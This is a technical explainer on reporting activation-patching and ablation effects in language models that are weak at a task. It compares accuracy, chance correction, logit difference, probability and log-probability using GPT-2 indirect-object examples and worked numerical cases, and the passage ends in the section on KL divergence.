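# Reporting patching and ablation effects when the model is weak at the task

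## What patching and ablation measure, and what a weak clean run changes

In activation patching and ablation, a researcher runs a language model on a prompt, overwrites some of the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and measures how the answer changes. A large change suggests that the overwritten part matters for the task. Both techniques belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computation. Researchers still use both on old and new models. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) patched GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the much newer Qwen3.5-9B.

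Researchers usually report the change caused by patching or ablation relative to how well the unmodified model does the task. This works when the model does the task well. If the model barely beats guessing, or if a study compares a task the model does well with one it does badly, the same measured change can be reported as negligible or as half the mechanism, depending on the formula.

### Heads, logits and the three runs

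In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the right next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong one is "John", the subject. This task, indirect object identification, became a standard test case after *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small does it.

GPT-2 small, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head at the final "to" can add information about the earlier name "Mary" to the residual stream at "to". GPT-2 small has 144 heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. The other main components, MLP layers, transform the vector at each position separately. *Understanding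 AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream at any depth as the input embedding plus the sum of all head and MLP outputs so far. Because these outputs are added together, researchers can swap one head's contribution and leave the others in place.

After the last layer the model turns the vector at "to" into one raw score, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the informative quantity is a difference:

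logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

A logit difference of 0 means the two names are equally probable, and a difference of 3 means "Mary" is about twenty times as probable as "John". Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small over 100,000 prompts of this type. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) defines the three runs that a patching experiment needs. In the clean run, the model reads the original prompt and the researcher stores its activations. In the corrupted run, the model reads an altered prompt. In the patched run, the model reads the altered prompt again, but the researcher replaces one corrupted activation with the stored clean one, and the model recomputes everything downstream.

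What the experiment can find depends on how the prompt is altered. If "Mary gave an apple to" replaces "John gave an apple to", then "John" becomes the right answer and the logit difference should turn negative. If "Bob gave an apple to" replaces it, neither Mary nor John is a better answer, and the logit difference should fall to near zero. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use the Bob version to search for circuits in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. An older method keeps the words and adds heavy random noise to the embeddings of the important ones. Zhang and Nanda advise against it because they found signs that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text does not produce. With any of these methods, patching reveals only components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. A head that detects only that a name should come next does the same thing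 in both runs, so patching it has no effect.

The procedure above is denoising. The researcher patches clean activations into the corrupted run and looks for those that restore the answer "Mary". In noising, the researcher patches corrupted activations into the clean run and looks for those that remove that answer. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two tests are not symmetric, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show with a toy case in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Suppose component C gives the right answer only if A and B both send it clean signals. Denoising A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, but noising A alone breaks the answer. If C instead needs a clean signal from only one of them, denoising A is enough to restore the answer, and noising A has no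 effect because B's signal is still clean. Denoising also tends to overstate the importance of late components. The clean activation of a head in layer 10 already contains the results of clean computation in layers 1 to 9, so restoring it can bring back the answer without any repair to the earlier heads.

### Ablation and circuits

Ablation overwrites a component's output in the clean run with something that should carry no information about this particular prompt. The options differ in what goes in. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares these, among others:

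- zero ablation: the number 0;
- mean ablation: the component's average output over a set of prompts;
- resample ablation: its output on another prompt, drawn at random;
- counterfactual ablation: its output on a matched, neutral prompt, such as the one with Bob;
- optimal ablation: a constant that the researcher finds by optimisation.

Ablation that replaces an activation with one from a matched prompt is the same operation as noising. Replacing the activation with zero is the crudest choice. Wang and colleagues point out that later components may rely on a head's average output as a built-in offset, and they got noisy results when they removed it. They used mean ablation instead, averaging over sentences with three unrelated names. Ordinary indirect-object prompts all repeat a name, so averaging over them would have preserved the information that a name repeats.

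A circuit is a subset of a model's components and their connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of a behaviour. In rough outline, the circuit that Wang and colleagues propose for the running prompt starts with Duplicate Token Heads, which are active at the second "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads pass this signal to the final position, where it steers the Name Mover Heads away from "John". The Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. The circuit has 26 heads, including supporting heads. When the researchers ablated everything outside it, the average logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56.

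Individual effects inside a circuit need careful interpretation even in a model that does the task almost perfectly. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover Heads together, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads, which they named Backup Name Mover Heads, took over their function. A small ablation effect therefore doesn't show that a component did nothing in the clean run. Kadu and colleagues ask whether a head that moves the logit difference by 0.5 would still do so after a change to an earlier head. Patching one place at a time generally doesn't show this. They tested it directly on the link from an S-Inhibition Head to a Name Mover Head. With the Name Mover's output held fixed, changing the earlier head altered the Name Mover's effect by 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. This small change is reassuring for this link, but they call the result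 exploratory, and it comes from a model with a strong clean run.

### How much clean performance varies

Few combinations of model and task have accuracy comparable to GPT-2 small's on indirect objects. Mueller and colleagues report how often four models answer correctly when nothing inside them is changed. The scores below are for greedy decoding, in which the model writes its most probable token at each step. The multiple-choice questions have four options and ask for a colour stated in the prompt. The science questions come from ARC, a grade-school test.

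| Task | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Multiple choice | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Addition | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Subtraction | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Science, easy | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Science, hard | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

These are the benchmark's 2025 figures for small models that researchers often study, and they don't show what leading models can do. They matter a good deal for interpretability work because scoring a method across the whole table means testing it on cases with figures ranging from 0.00 to 1.00.

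The scores also depend on the scoring rule. Llama, the largest of the four models, has the lowest score on indirect objects, but all four score 1.00 when only the two names count. When Llama fails, it writes some third word but still ranks "Mary" above "John", so it is strong on this task by logit difference. GPT-2 small remains weak on multiple choice. Its score rises from 0.06 to 0.30 when only the four listed letters count, which is only slightly above the 0.25 expected from guessing.

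Competence also varies within a single task. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested GPT-2 small on 300 indirect-object prompts with eight different objects, and its greedy answer was correct on 79.7% of them. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts where the object was "the keys" and on 19 of the other 255. The failure rate for "the keys" was at least 75% in each of five random samples of prompts. Their score counts any first word other than the right name as a failure, so it doesn't distinguish confusing the two people from starting a different phrase. Wang and colleagues produced clearer errors by adding another mention of Mary, in a sentence such as "Mary had a good day." The average logit difference fell to 1.23, and "John" outranked "Mary" on 23.4% of prompts. Adding a mention of John instead, as a control, did not hurt performance.

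Researchers sometimes patch a model even when its clean run is weak. Zhang and Nanda, for example, ran their factual-recall experiments on 145 pairs of prompts like "The Eiffel Tower is in", on which GPT-2 XL had an average accuracy of 49.0%.

### A worked example with a strong and a weak condition

In an invented example, a model chooses between two answers, such as "Mary" and "John", in two conditions, which might be two prompt formats or two tasks. The corrupted run has a logit difference of 0 in both conditions. The clean run's logit difference averages 3.0 in the strong condition and 0.3 in the weak one. In both, it is normally distributed across prompts with a standard deviation of 2.

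The model is right on a prompt when the logit difference is above zero. Clean accuracy is therefore Φ(3.0/2) ≈ 93% in the strong condition and Φ(0.3/2) ≈ 56% in the weak one, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A standard deviation of 2 is somewhat wide but plausible. If the logit differences that Wang and colleagues measured were normally distributed, their averages and error rates would imply standard deviations of about 1.4 on ordinary prompts and 1.7 on prompts with the extra Mary.

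Now the researcher restores one head from the clean run into the corrupted run, and the logit difference rises by 0.15 in each condition. A common way to report this is the fraction recovered:

fraction recovered = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

| | Strong condition | Weak condition |
|---|---|---|
| Clean logit difference | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Corrupted logit difference | 0 | 0 |
| Clean accuracy | 93% | 56% |
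| Logit difference with the head restored | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Fraction recovered | 5% | 50% |

The head does the same thing in both columns. If a paper reported only the last row, readers might conclude that the head is a minor contributor in the strong condition and the core of the mechanism in the weak one.

### Helping the right answer and explaining the model

Part of the problem is that readers can take a figure like 50% to show either whether the component helps the model answer correctly or whether it explains what the model does, including its errors.

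The components that help a model answer correctly may not fully explain its output, even for GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. Wang and colleagues found two heads that write against the correct name, and patching either one causes a large rise in the logit difference. They called these Negative Name Mover Heads and speculated that they hedge the model's predictions, which would limit the penalty for confident mistakes during training. An explanation of what helps the model say "Mary" can omit these heads, but an explanation of why it is no more confident in "Mary" must include them. An average score may not reveal the omission. A simpler circuit, without the negative heads and the backup heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the complete circuit differed from it by 0.46. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that an analysis that finds half of the helpful components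 and none of the harmful ones can seem to have recovered everything, and they call the problem unsolved.

Mueller and colleagues observe that the literature uses "faithfulness" for both aims, sometimes within the same study. They split it into two scores, one that rewards components that improve performance and another that rewards a close match to the full model in either direction.

In the strong condition of the invented example, confusing support for the right answer with support for the model's answer makes little difference. The model answers correctly on 93% of prompts, so a component that supports one mostly supports the other. In the weak condition, it answers correctly on only 56%. Suppose the clean logit difference on one prompt is −1.5 and the model wrongly answers "John". If restoring the head adds 0.15 there as well, the head pushes towards the right answer and against the model's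 answer. Another head that contributed −0.5 on the same prompt would push away from the right answer, but it would account for a third of the model's preference for "John".

The average of 0.3 is small because clear preferences for "Mary" and clear preferences for "John" largely cancel. The mean absolute clean logit difference is about 1.6 in the weak condition and about 3.1 in the strong condition. The head's effect of 0.15 logits is roughly 9% of the first value and 5% of the second.

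## Accuracy: chance level, floor and ceiling

Accuracy, the share of prompts that a model answers correctly, is the easiest way to report what patching or ablation did. A reader who knows nothing about logits can understand that ablating a head cut correct answers from 90% to 70%. The researcher also doesn't have to choose one wrong answer for comparison, as they would for the logit difference. If an ablation halves every logit, the logit difference halves too, but accuracy stays the same because the same answer still comes first on every prompt.

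However, an intervention can greatly strengthen or weaken the right answer without changing which answer ranks first, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

### Only margins that cross zero count

The margin on a prompt is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit among the other permitted answers. With two permitted answers it is simply the logit difference. The model is right when the margin is above zero, so the calculation from the worked example applies to any normally distributed margins with mean m and standard deviation s:

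accuracy = Φ(m / s)

and an intervention that lowers every margin by d changes it to

accuracy after = Φ((m − d) / s)

A prompt switches from right to wrong exactly when its clean margin is between 0 and d. The table shows three conditions with s = 2, where an ablation lowers every margin by 1 logit.

| Mean clean margin | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after ablation | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
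| 5 | 99.4% | 97.7% | about 2 |
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 40.1% | about 20 |
| −5 | 0.6% | 0.1% | about 0.5 |

The internal change is the same in all three rows, but its effect on accuracy looks large in the middle and negligible at the ceiling and floor. When s = 2, a uniform shift of 1 logit can lower accuracy by at most 20 points, and it does so at a mean of 0.5, where the band between 0 and 1 is centred on the distribution. Reporting the loss as a share of clean accuracy is also misleading, because the three losses become 2%, 33% and 78%, and the condition with almost no correct answers appears to have the largest effect.

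A weak model can be in the middle row or the bottom one, depending on the task. If it is at chance between two names, its margins centre on zero, where accuracy is most sensitive to changes in the margin. If it generates the answer freely, the right token competes with the whole vocabulary, and the average margin can be far below zero. Poor clean performance can therefore either exaggerate an effect on accuracy or hide it.

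The threshold causes particular trouble when researchers patch components one at a time to find out which matter. Suppose the corrupted run has a margin of −2.5 and each of five heads adds 1 when restored. Restoring any one of them leaves the answer wrong, so all five appear irrelevant. Restoring them one after another flips the answer at the third head, so whichever head is third appears to account for the whole effect. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of both errors and show a case from GPT-2 medium with a prompt about the city of the Eiffel Tower. The rank of the right answer jumps near layer 15 and doesn't respond to the other changes in its logit. They recommend continuous metrics for this kind of search, but consider accuracy a better fit for confirming a proposed circuit, where the question is whether the model still gets the answer right.

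### Chance level

A model that knows the answer to a share k of the questions, and guesses evenly on the rest, has an accuracy of k + (1 − k) × chance. Solving for k gives the usual correction:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Chance correction puts tests with different numbers of options on one scale. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), which tests whether models can identify the numerical precision they run at, uses chance-corrected scores because some of its question formats have three options and another has two. A raw accuracy of 60% becomes 40% after correction with three options and 20% with two.

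In the weak condition of the invented example, clean accuracy was 56% on a two-answer task, or 12% after correction for chance. An ablation that lowers accuracy to 50% brings the corrected score to 0%, removing all the competence that accuracy can measure. In the strong condition, the same six-point loss, from 93% to 87%, lowers the corrected score only from 86% to 74%. Yet the weak condition needs a smaller internal change to lose those six points. With a standard deviation of 2, a uniform drop of 0.3 logits is enough, compared with about 0.7 in the strong condition.

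A model can also score at chance while having some information about the answer. For example, a model might have a bias of 3 logits towards "yes" on a yes/no test where half the correct answers are "yes". If the correct answer gets an extra 0.5 logits, the logit difference between the correct and incorrect answers is 3.5 when "yes" is correct and −2.5 when "no" is correct. Accuracy is exactly 50%, but the average logit difference is 0.5, and a patch could change that average without changing accuracy.

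If accuracy on a two-answer task is below 50% by more than sampling error, the model tends to prefer the wrong answer, which it can do only if something in the prompt or the model correlates with the right one. In the middle row of the table, accuracy ends at 40.1%, or −20% after correction. An ablation that only deleted information about the answer should leave accuracy near 50%. A fall to 40% suggests that something still pushes towards the wrong answer, such as a head favouring "John" that the ablated head had outweighed. Accuracy below chance is expected when a researcher patches in activations from a prompt with the names swapped, since those activations carry information favouring the other name.

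The chance level can be higher than one divided by the number of options. If 56% of the right answers in a test are "yes", a model that always writes "yes" is right 56% of the time. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that models can often answer multiple-choice questions from popular benchmarks when they see only the options. Suppose a model gets 40% that way on a four-option test and 45% when it also sees the question. Its corrected score is 27% if chance is set at the nominal 25%, but 8% if chance is set at the 40% it gets without the question. The 8% is the relevant figure for a patching study of how a model uses the question.

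### Sampling error and paired prompts

Small drops near chance are easy to get by luck. If a researcher measures 56% on one set of n prompts and 50% on another, the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.56 × 0.44 + 0.50 × 0.50) / n]

The standard error of the difference is 7.0 percentage points for 100 prompts and 2.2 for 1,000. A difference conventionally needs to be about twice its standard error to count as statistically significant, so a six-point drop with 100 prompts would not qualify.

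The comparison is much more precise if the clean and ablated models answer the same prompts, because hard prompts tend to be hard for both. What matters then is how many answers change. If a share b of prompts goes from right to wrong and a share c goes from wrong to right, accuracy falls by b − c, with a standard error of

√[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n]

| How accuracy falls from 56% to 50% | Standard error, 100 prompts | Standard error, 1,000 prompts |
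|---|---|---|
| Different prompts in the two runs | 7.0 points | 2.2 points |
| Same prompts, 10% lost and 4% gained | 3.7 points | 1.2 points |
| Same prompts, 6% lost and none gained | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of paired, question-by-question comparison between two models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how much pairing helps on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models near 50% accuracy, a difference must be about 11 points to be significant without pairing, and about 8 with it. Averaging several sampled answers to each problem as well lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points. A model and its ablated copy probably share more errors than two separate models do, so pairing should help at least as much in ablation studies.

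Publishing b and c separately also shows when broken and repaired answers cancel out. An ablation that breaks 10% of the answers and repairs another 10% has no net effect on accuracy, but the component clearly matters. Such cancellation is a real possibility in a weak condition, where there are many wrong answers to repair.

More prompts help less when they are variations on a few templates. Moghadasi and Ghaderi recorded GPT-2 small failures concentrated in prompts about "the keys", and a hundred more such prompts would add little independent evidence. At the floor, the number of prompts also limits what a study can detect. With 100 prompts, true accuracies of 0.6% and 0.1% will usually both produce zero or one correct answer.

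### What counts as a correct answer

A model's accuracy on a task depends on how the researcher scores it. Mueller and colleagues score both the model's free (greedy) answers and its ranking of a fixed list of candidates, which they call ranked-choice scoring. On the easy science questions, GPT-2 small scores 0.03 on free answers and 0.23, about the level of guessing, when only the four letters count. The chance level of 0.25 applies only when the choice is restricted to those letters, so the 0.03 means that the model mostly writes something other than the right letter, not that it prefers wrong options.

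Ranked-choice accuracy can never be lower than greedy accuracy on the same single-token answers, because a token with the highest logit in the whole vocabulary also has the highest logit among the candidates. But the two scores can lead to different conclusions about which components matter. Suppose a head raises the logits of all names equally when a name should come next. Ablating it could make the model write "the" instead of "Mary", which lowers greedy accuracy. Ranked-choice accuracy wouldn't change if "Mary" still had a higher logit than "John". Mueller and colleagues regard ranked-choice scoring as closer to the logit difference they use to evaluate circuits, but they treat greedy accuracy as the relevant prerequisite for testing whether a model represents a particular variable.

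Accuracy can also depend on how many tokens an answer spans. In the benchmark's arithmetic tasks, Llama-3.1 and GPT-2 represent a number as one token, but Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 split it into digits, and Mueller and colleagues require every digit to match. If the chance of getting each digit right is p and errors are independent, the accuracy on L digits is p^L. An ablation that lowers p from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces accuracy by 10 points on one-digit answers and 22 points on three-digit answers (from 73% to 51%). If it lowers p from 0.3 to 0.2, three-digit accuracy falls by only 2 points, from 2.7% to 0.8%. Part of any difference between these models in an arithmetic ablation could therefore come from how they split numbers.

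Ranking answers longer than one token requires deciding whether to adjust for length. Each extra token lowers an answer's total probability, so raw scores favour short options, as *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) points out. For example, a two-token option with probability 0.5 per token has a higher total probability than a four-token option with 0.6 per token (0.25 against 0.13), despite its lower average per token. The paper also distinguishes prompts that show the model the alternatives from prompts that don't, and answers given as letters from answers given as text.

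Even the letters used to label the answer options can change a model's accuracy. Qwen-2.5 0.5B answers all the colour questions in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark correctly when the options are labelled A to D, but only 52% when the labels are random letters such as E, Z, F and L. On the easy science questions, the same change lowers its accuracy from 73% to 26%. The benchmark provides these relabelled questions as corrupted prompts for patching, so a model can be accurate on the clean prompts but weak on the corrupted ones.

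For larger models, the evidence is mixed on whether answer format changes model rankings. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared multiple-choice and free answers on 850 items from one day's news questions. GPT-5 scored about 15% lower on free answers, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, where another language model checks each free answer against a reference, the rankings of several models changed significantly. Even if the ranking stays the same, format can matter in an ablation study, because a lower clean accuracy can change how strongly accuracy responds to the same internal effect.

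### The dispute over sudden abilities

The effect of thresholds on accuracy became well known through a debate about "emergent abilities", which researchers had reported as absent in small models and appearing abruptly and unpredictably in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed many of these jumps to how the tasks were scored. More than 92% of the claimed cases on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing metrics: exact match, and whether the correct option in a multiple-choice question had the highest probability.

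Schaeffer and colleagues explain the jump in exact-match accuracy with the formula p^L, where p is the chance of getting each token right and L is the number of tokens in the answer. If p rises smoothly with model size, accuracy on a five-digit answer stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. They tested this on multiplication and addition with the GPT-3 family. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the jump became a smooth improvement. With more test questions, they found that even the small models scored above chance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, defines a measured ability as the probability that a continuous score exceeds a threshold, which is the margin formula above with model size in place of the intervention.

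Later work found jumps that remain when the metric changes, a possibility Schaeffer and colleagues had not ruled out. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' scores on two broad knowledge tests during training. Accuracy, the probability of the right choice and the Brier score (a squared error on the probabilities) all began to improve at about the same level of training loss. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that some tasks, including modular arithmetic, still show discontinuities under the replacement metrics. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared addition models trained from different random seeds, using a continuous measure, each model's worst loss on any token. The models still fell into two clusters, so the threshold can't be the only cause of the jumps.

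Barez and colleagues conclude that metrics explain some reported jumps in behaviour but not all, and that it remains unclear which jumps reflect real changes in mechanism. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used patching to investigate this in Pythia models, which have published checkpoints from throughout training. They found the first checkpoint that answered a given prompt correctly and copied its attention patterns into the previous checkpoint, which still failed. Patching the sixteen heads with the largest individual effects closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints in the probability of the correct token. The tasks included indirect object identification.

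Patching a failing model was informative here, partly because the researchers used a continuous score. However, Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value, so a steady rise in the logits could account for part of the jump in probability. The attention patterns are separate evidence that the model changed internally. On a repetition task, two of the important heads went from nearly uniform attention to clear previous-token and copying patterns between the two checkpoints.

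## Logit difference, log-probability and probability

The model converts logits to probabilities by exponentiating them. If z(t) is the logit of token t, then

p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(j))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Writing r for the right answer and w for a chosen wrong one, the three common continuous metrics are:

- probability: p(r)
- log-probability: log p(r) = z(r) − log Σ exp(z(j))
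- logit difference: z(r) − z(w) = log [p(r) / p(w)]

The logit difference depends on the logits of only two tokens, because the softmax's normalizing sum cancels, while log-probability and probability depend on the logits of every token in the vocabulary.

### How one shift appears in each metric

Suppose a patch adds d to the right answer's logit and changes nothing else. The logit difference rises by d, whatever its starting value. The probability goes from p to

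p e^d / (1 − p + p e^d)

and the log-probability rises by d − log(1 − p + p e^d). The table shows what happens when d = 2.

| Probability before | Probability after | Gain in probability | Gain in log-probability | Gain in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.6 points | 1.99 | 2 |
| 1% | 6.9% | 5.9 points | 1.94 | 2 |
| 27% | 73% | 46 points | 1.00 | 2 |
| 90% | 98.5% | 8.5 points | 0.09 | 2 |
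| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 points | 0.01 | 2 |

Probability responds most to a change in the right answer's logit when that answer is about as probable as all other tokens combined. This acts as a softer version of accuracy's threshold, so probability exaggerates effects near that point and shrinks them everywhere else. Log-probability follows the logit almost exactly while the right answer is improbable, and levels off once the answer has most of the probability.

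Another advantage of the logit difference is that contributions to it roughly add up. Each logit is a linear function of the final residual stream, so each head or MLP layer adds its own amount to the difference. If the right answer starts at a probability of 1% and three identical heads each add 2 to its logit, restoring them one after another raises the probability to 7%, 36% and 80%. Measured by probability, the third head seems to contribute about 45 points and the first only 6, although both add the same amount to the logit.

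Components' contributions to the logits add only approximately, because the model first rescales the residual stream by a factor that depends on everything in it. Components also respond to each other, as the Backup Name Mover Heads do. Heimersheim and Nanda still trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree, because a component can easily add a fixed number of logits but not a fixed number of percentage points.

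### Where GPT-2 XL recalls facts

Much of the field's preference for logit difference goes back to Zhang and Nanda. In one experiment, they tested a 2022 hypothesis by Meng and colleagues that models recall a fact while processing the last token of its subject, such as the end of "Eiffel Tower". They corrupted the subject in their 145 pairs of factual prompts, either by replacing it with another ("The Colosseum is in") or by adding noise. They then restored GPT-2 XL's clean MLP outputs at one token position and five adjacent layers at a time.

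They scored every patch by the probability of the right answer and by the logit difference divided by the total effect. For each metric, they summed the effects over all layers and divided the sum for the last subject token by the sum for the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

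With a swapped subject, the last token appears more than four times as important as the middle ones when measured by probability, but about equally important when measured by logit difference. With noise, which position appears more important depends on the metric. The same pattern appeared with other window sizes and in GPT-J, a larger model. The exponential could produce this pattern if restoring the last token lifts "Paris" into the range where probability rises steeply, while restoring the middle tokens leaves it improbable. The experiment doesn't establish this as the cause, but a claim that recall is concentrated at one token needs more evidence than probability alone.

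### Components that push against the answer

Probability can't fall below zero, which limits how harmful a component can appear. Zhang and Nanda showed this with the two Negative Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the original correct answer had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over heads, which meant about −0.027 on the negative side. They missed one of the negative heads because its effect was only −0.022. When they replaced all three name mentions with unrelated names, the answer's probability fell to 0.0005, and they detected neither head by probability. They detected both heads by logit difference in both experiments.

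The same limit applies to ablating helpful components in a weak model. If the clean probability of the right answer is 2%, removing even the most important head can lower that probability by at most 2 percentage points. Removing a harmful head could raise it by up to 98 points, so ranking heads by the change in probability may put harmful heads far above helpful ones that move the logits just as much.

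Zhang and Nanda patched a four-layer transformer that completes argument names in Python documentation with only 56% accuracy and a logit difference of 0.5 on clean prompts. When they corrupted prompts by replacing words, they detected seven combinations of head and position by logit difference but only two by probability. With both metrics, they found the two heads that earlier work had identified as moving the argument name. It is uncertain whether the other five combinations belong to the mechanism, because a more sensitive metric can also pick up incidental effects.

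### When the model barely considers either answer

The logit difference shows which of two answers the model prefers, but not whether it would give either. The table shows two invented patches on the Mary and John task. The first adds 7 logits to both names. The second damages the model so badly that it no longer favours any name.

| | P(Mary) | P(John) | Log-probability of Mary | Logit difference |
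|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names improbable | 0.2% | 0.01% | −6.2 | 3.0 |
| After raising both names | 66% | 3.3% | −0.4 | 3.0 |
| Corrupted run | 1% | 80% | −4.6 | −4.4 |
| After damaging the model | 0.01% | 0.01% | −9.2 | 0 |

In the first row, the logit difference equals that of the strong condition in the earlier worked example, but the model almost never answers "Mary". The first patch makes "Mary" the most probable word but does not change the logit difference. The second patch makes "Mary" a hundred times less probable, yet it raises the logit difference by 4.4 because the probability of "John" falls by an even larger factor. If the clean run had a difference of +4.4, this damage would count as recovering half of the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this false positive because a corrupted run often gives the wrong answer a high probability. They advise checking the two answers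 separately.

Milder versions of the first row occur in practice. Zhang and Nanda's main text reports 49.0% as GPT-2 XL's accuracy on the factual prompts, but their appendix reports the same figure as the average probability of the right token, alongside an average logit difference of 6.85. That difference makes the right answer about 940 times as probable as the wrong one, while roughly half the probability goes to other words. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports that GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one on about 99% of its indirect-object prompts but answers correctly on about 91%, so on about 8% of them a third word ranks above both names.

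A low probability for the right answer is ambiguous by itself. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgments, compares the combined probability of words such as "acceptable" and "yes" with that of their opposites, on a log scale. It avoids raw probability because "acceptable" gets less than 0.1 on 59% of examples, where shifts in probability are negligible. On those examples, the model might be confidently answering "unacceptable", as the near-binary outputs described in the paper suggest, or it might be about to write something else. The total probability of both word lists would distinguish the two cases and is easy to report beside any logit difference.

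Another option is the probability difference, p(r) − p(w), which *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports alongside the logit difference for tasks where unnormalised logits can mislead. In the first row of the table it is only 0.002, which shows that the model is weak at the task. But it has the same steep and flat regions as probability. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) rejects an average probability difference because the values were too compressed.

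### Choosing the wrong answer

Indirect-object prompts offer an obvious wrong answer, and a strong model's main uncertainty is usually between the two names. With a weak model, many wrong answers may compete with the right one, and they may differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose the right option in a four-way question has a logit of 2.0, the wrong options have logits of 2.5, 0.5 and −1.0, and a patch lowers the highest wrong logit by 1.

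| Right answer compared with | Logit difference | Rise after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest wrong option | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Weakest wrong option | 3.0 | 0 |
| Mean of the two strongest wrong options | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean of all three wrong options | 1.3 | 0.33 |
| Mean of all four options | 1.0 | 0.25 |

The model gets this question wrong, but four of the five comparisons give a positive difference. The patch makes the model answer correctly, and the reported effect ranges from 0 to 1.

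Published studies differ in this way. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), on counting the characters in a word, uses the mean of the two most probable wrong tokens. Its second metric is the gap in probability between the right answer and the model's actual prediction, which would expose the error in the example. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the right answer with the mean of all four options. The animacy study averages over complete lists of animate and inanimate words. Its researchers worried that irrelevant words with low logits would dilute the signal, so they also tried keeping only the few words with the highest logits. They chose the full lists because those gave stable results across models.

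Any of these comparisons is defensible if it is chosen before seeing the results and used in every condition. In conditions where the model is weak, it makes sense to report at least the comparison with the strongest competing answer, since the correct answer has to score higher than that one for the model to be right.

### Averages and individual prompts

A mean logit difference can also come from a small number of prompts. Suppose the difference is +12 on 10 prompts and −1 on the other 90. The mean is 0.3, as in the weak condition of the worked example, but accuracy between the two names is 10% instead of 56%. If restoring a head adds 1.5 on those 10 prompts and nothing on the other 90, its mean effect is 0.15, which also matches the worked example.

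The median difference here, −1, reveals the problem, as does the share of prompts with a positive difference. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports the logit difference alongside a "logit flip" score, the percentage of prompts on which an intervention reverses the sign of the difference. A plot of the effect on each prompt against that prompt's clean difference would show more than these summary statistics.

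### What log-probability, rank and KL divergence add

Log-probability suits weak models better than its reputation suggests. Its main flaw, flattening near certainty, hardly matters when the right answer has a probability of 1%. It also shows the effect of both patches in the Mary and John table, because it compares the right answer with the whole vocabulary. However, it can't distinguish a head that identifies Mary from one that raises all names. It can also rise because a patch suppressed an unrelated token the model favoured, such as "the".

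Rank, the right answer's position in the vocabulary sorted by logit, shows how far the model is from giving that answer. The right name can have the same logit difference over the wrong name whether it ranks second or 400th. But as a measure of effect size, rank has the same threshold problem as accuracy.

KL divergence compares the full distributions of two runs:

KL = Σ p_clean(t) log [p_clean(t) / p_patched(t)]

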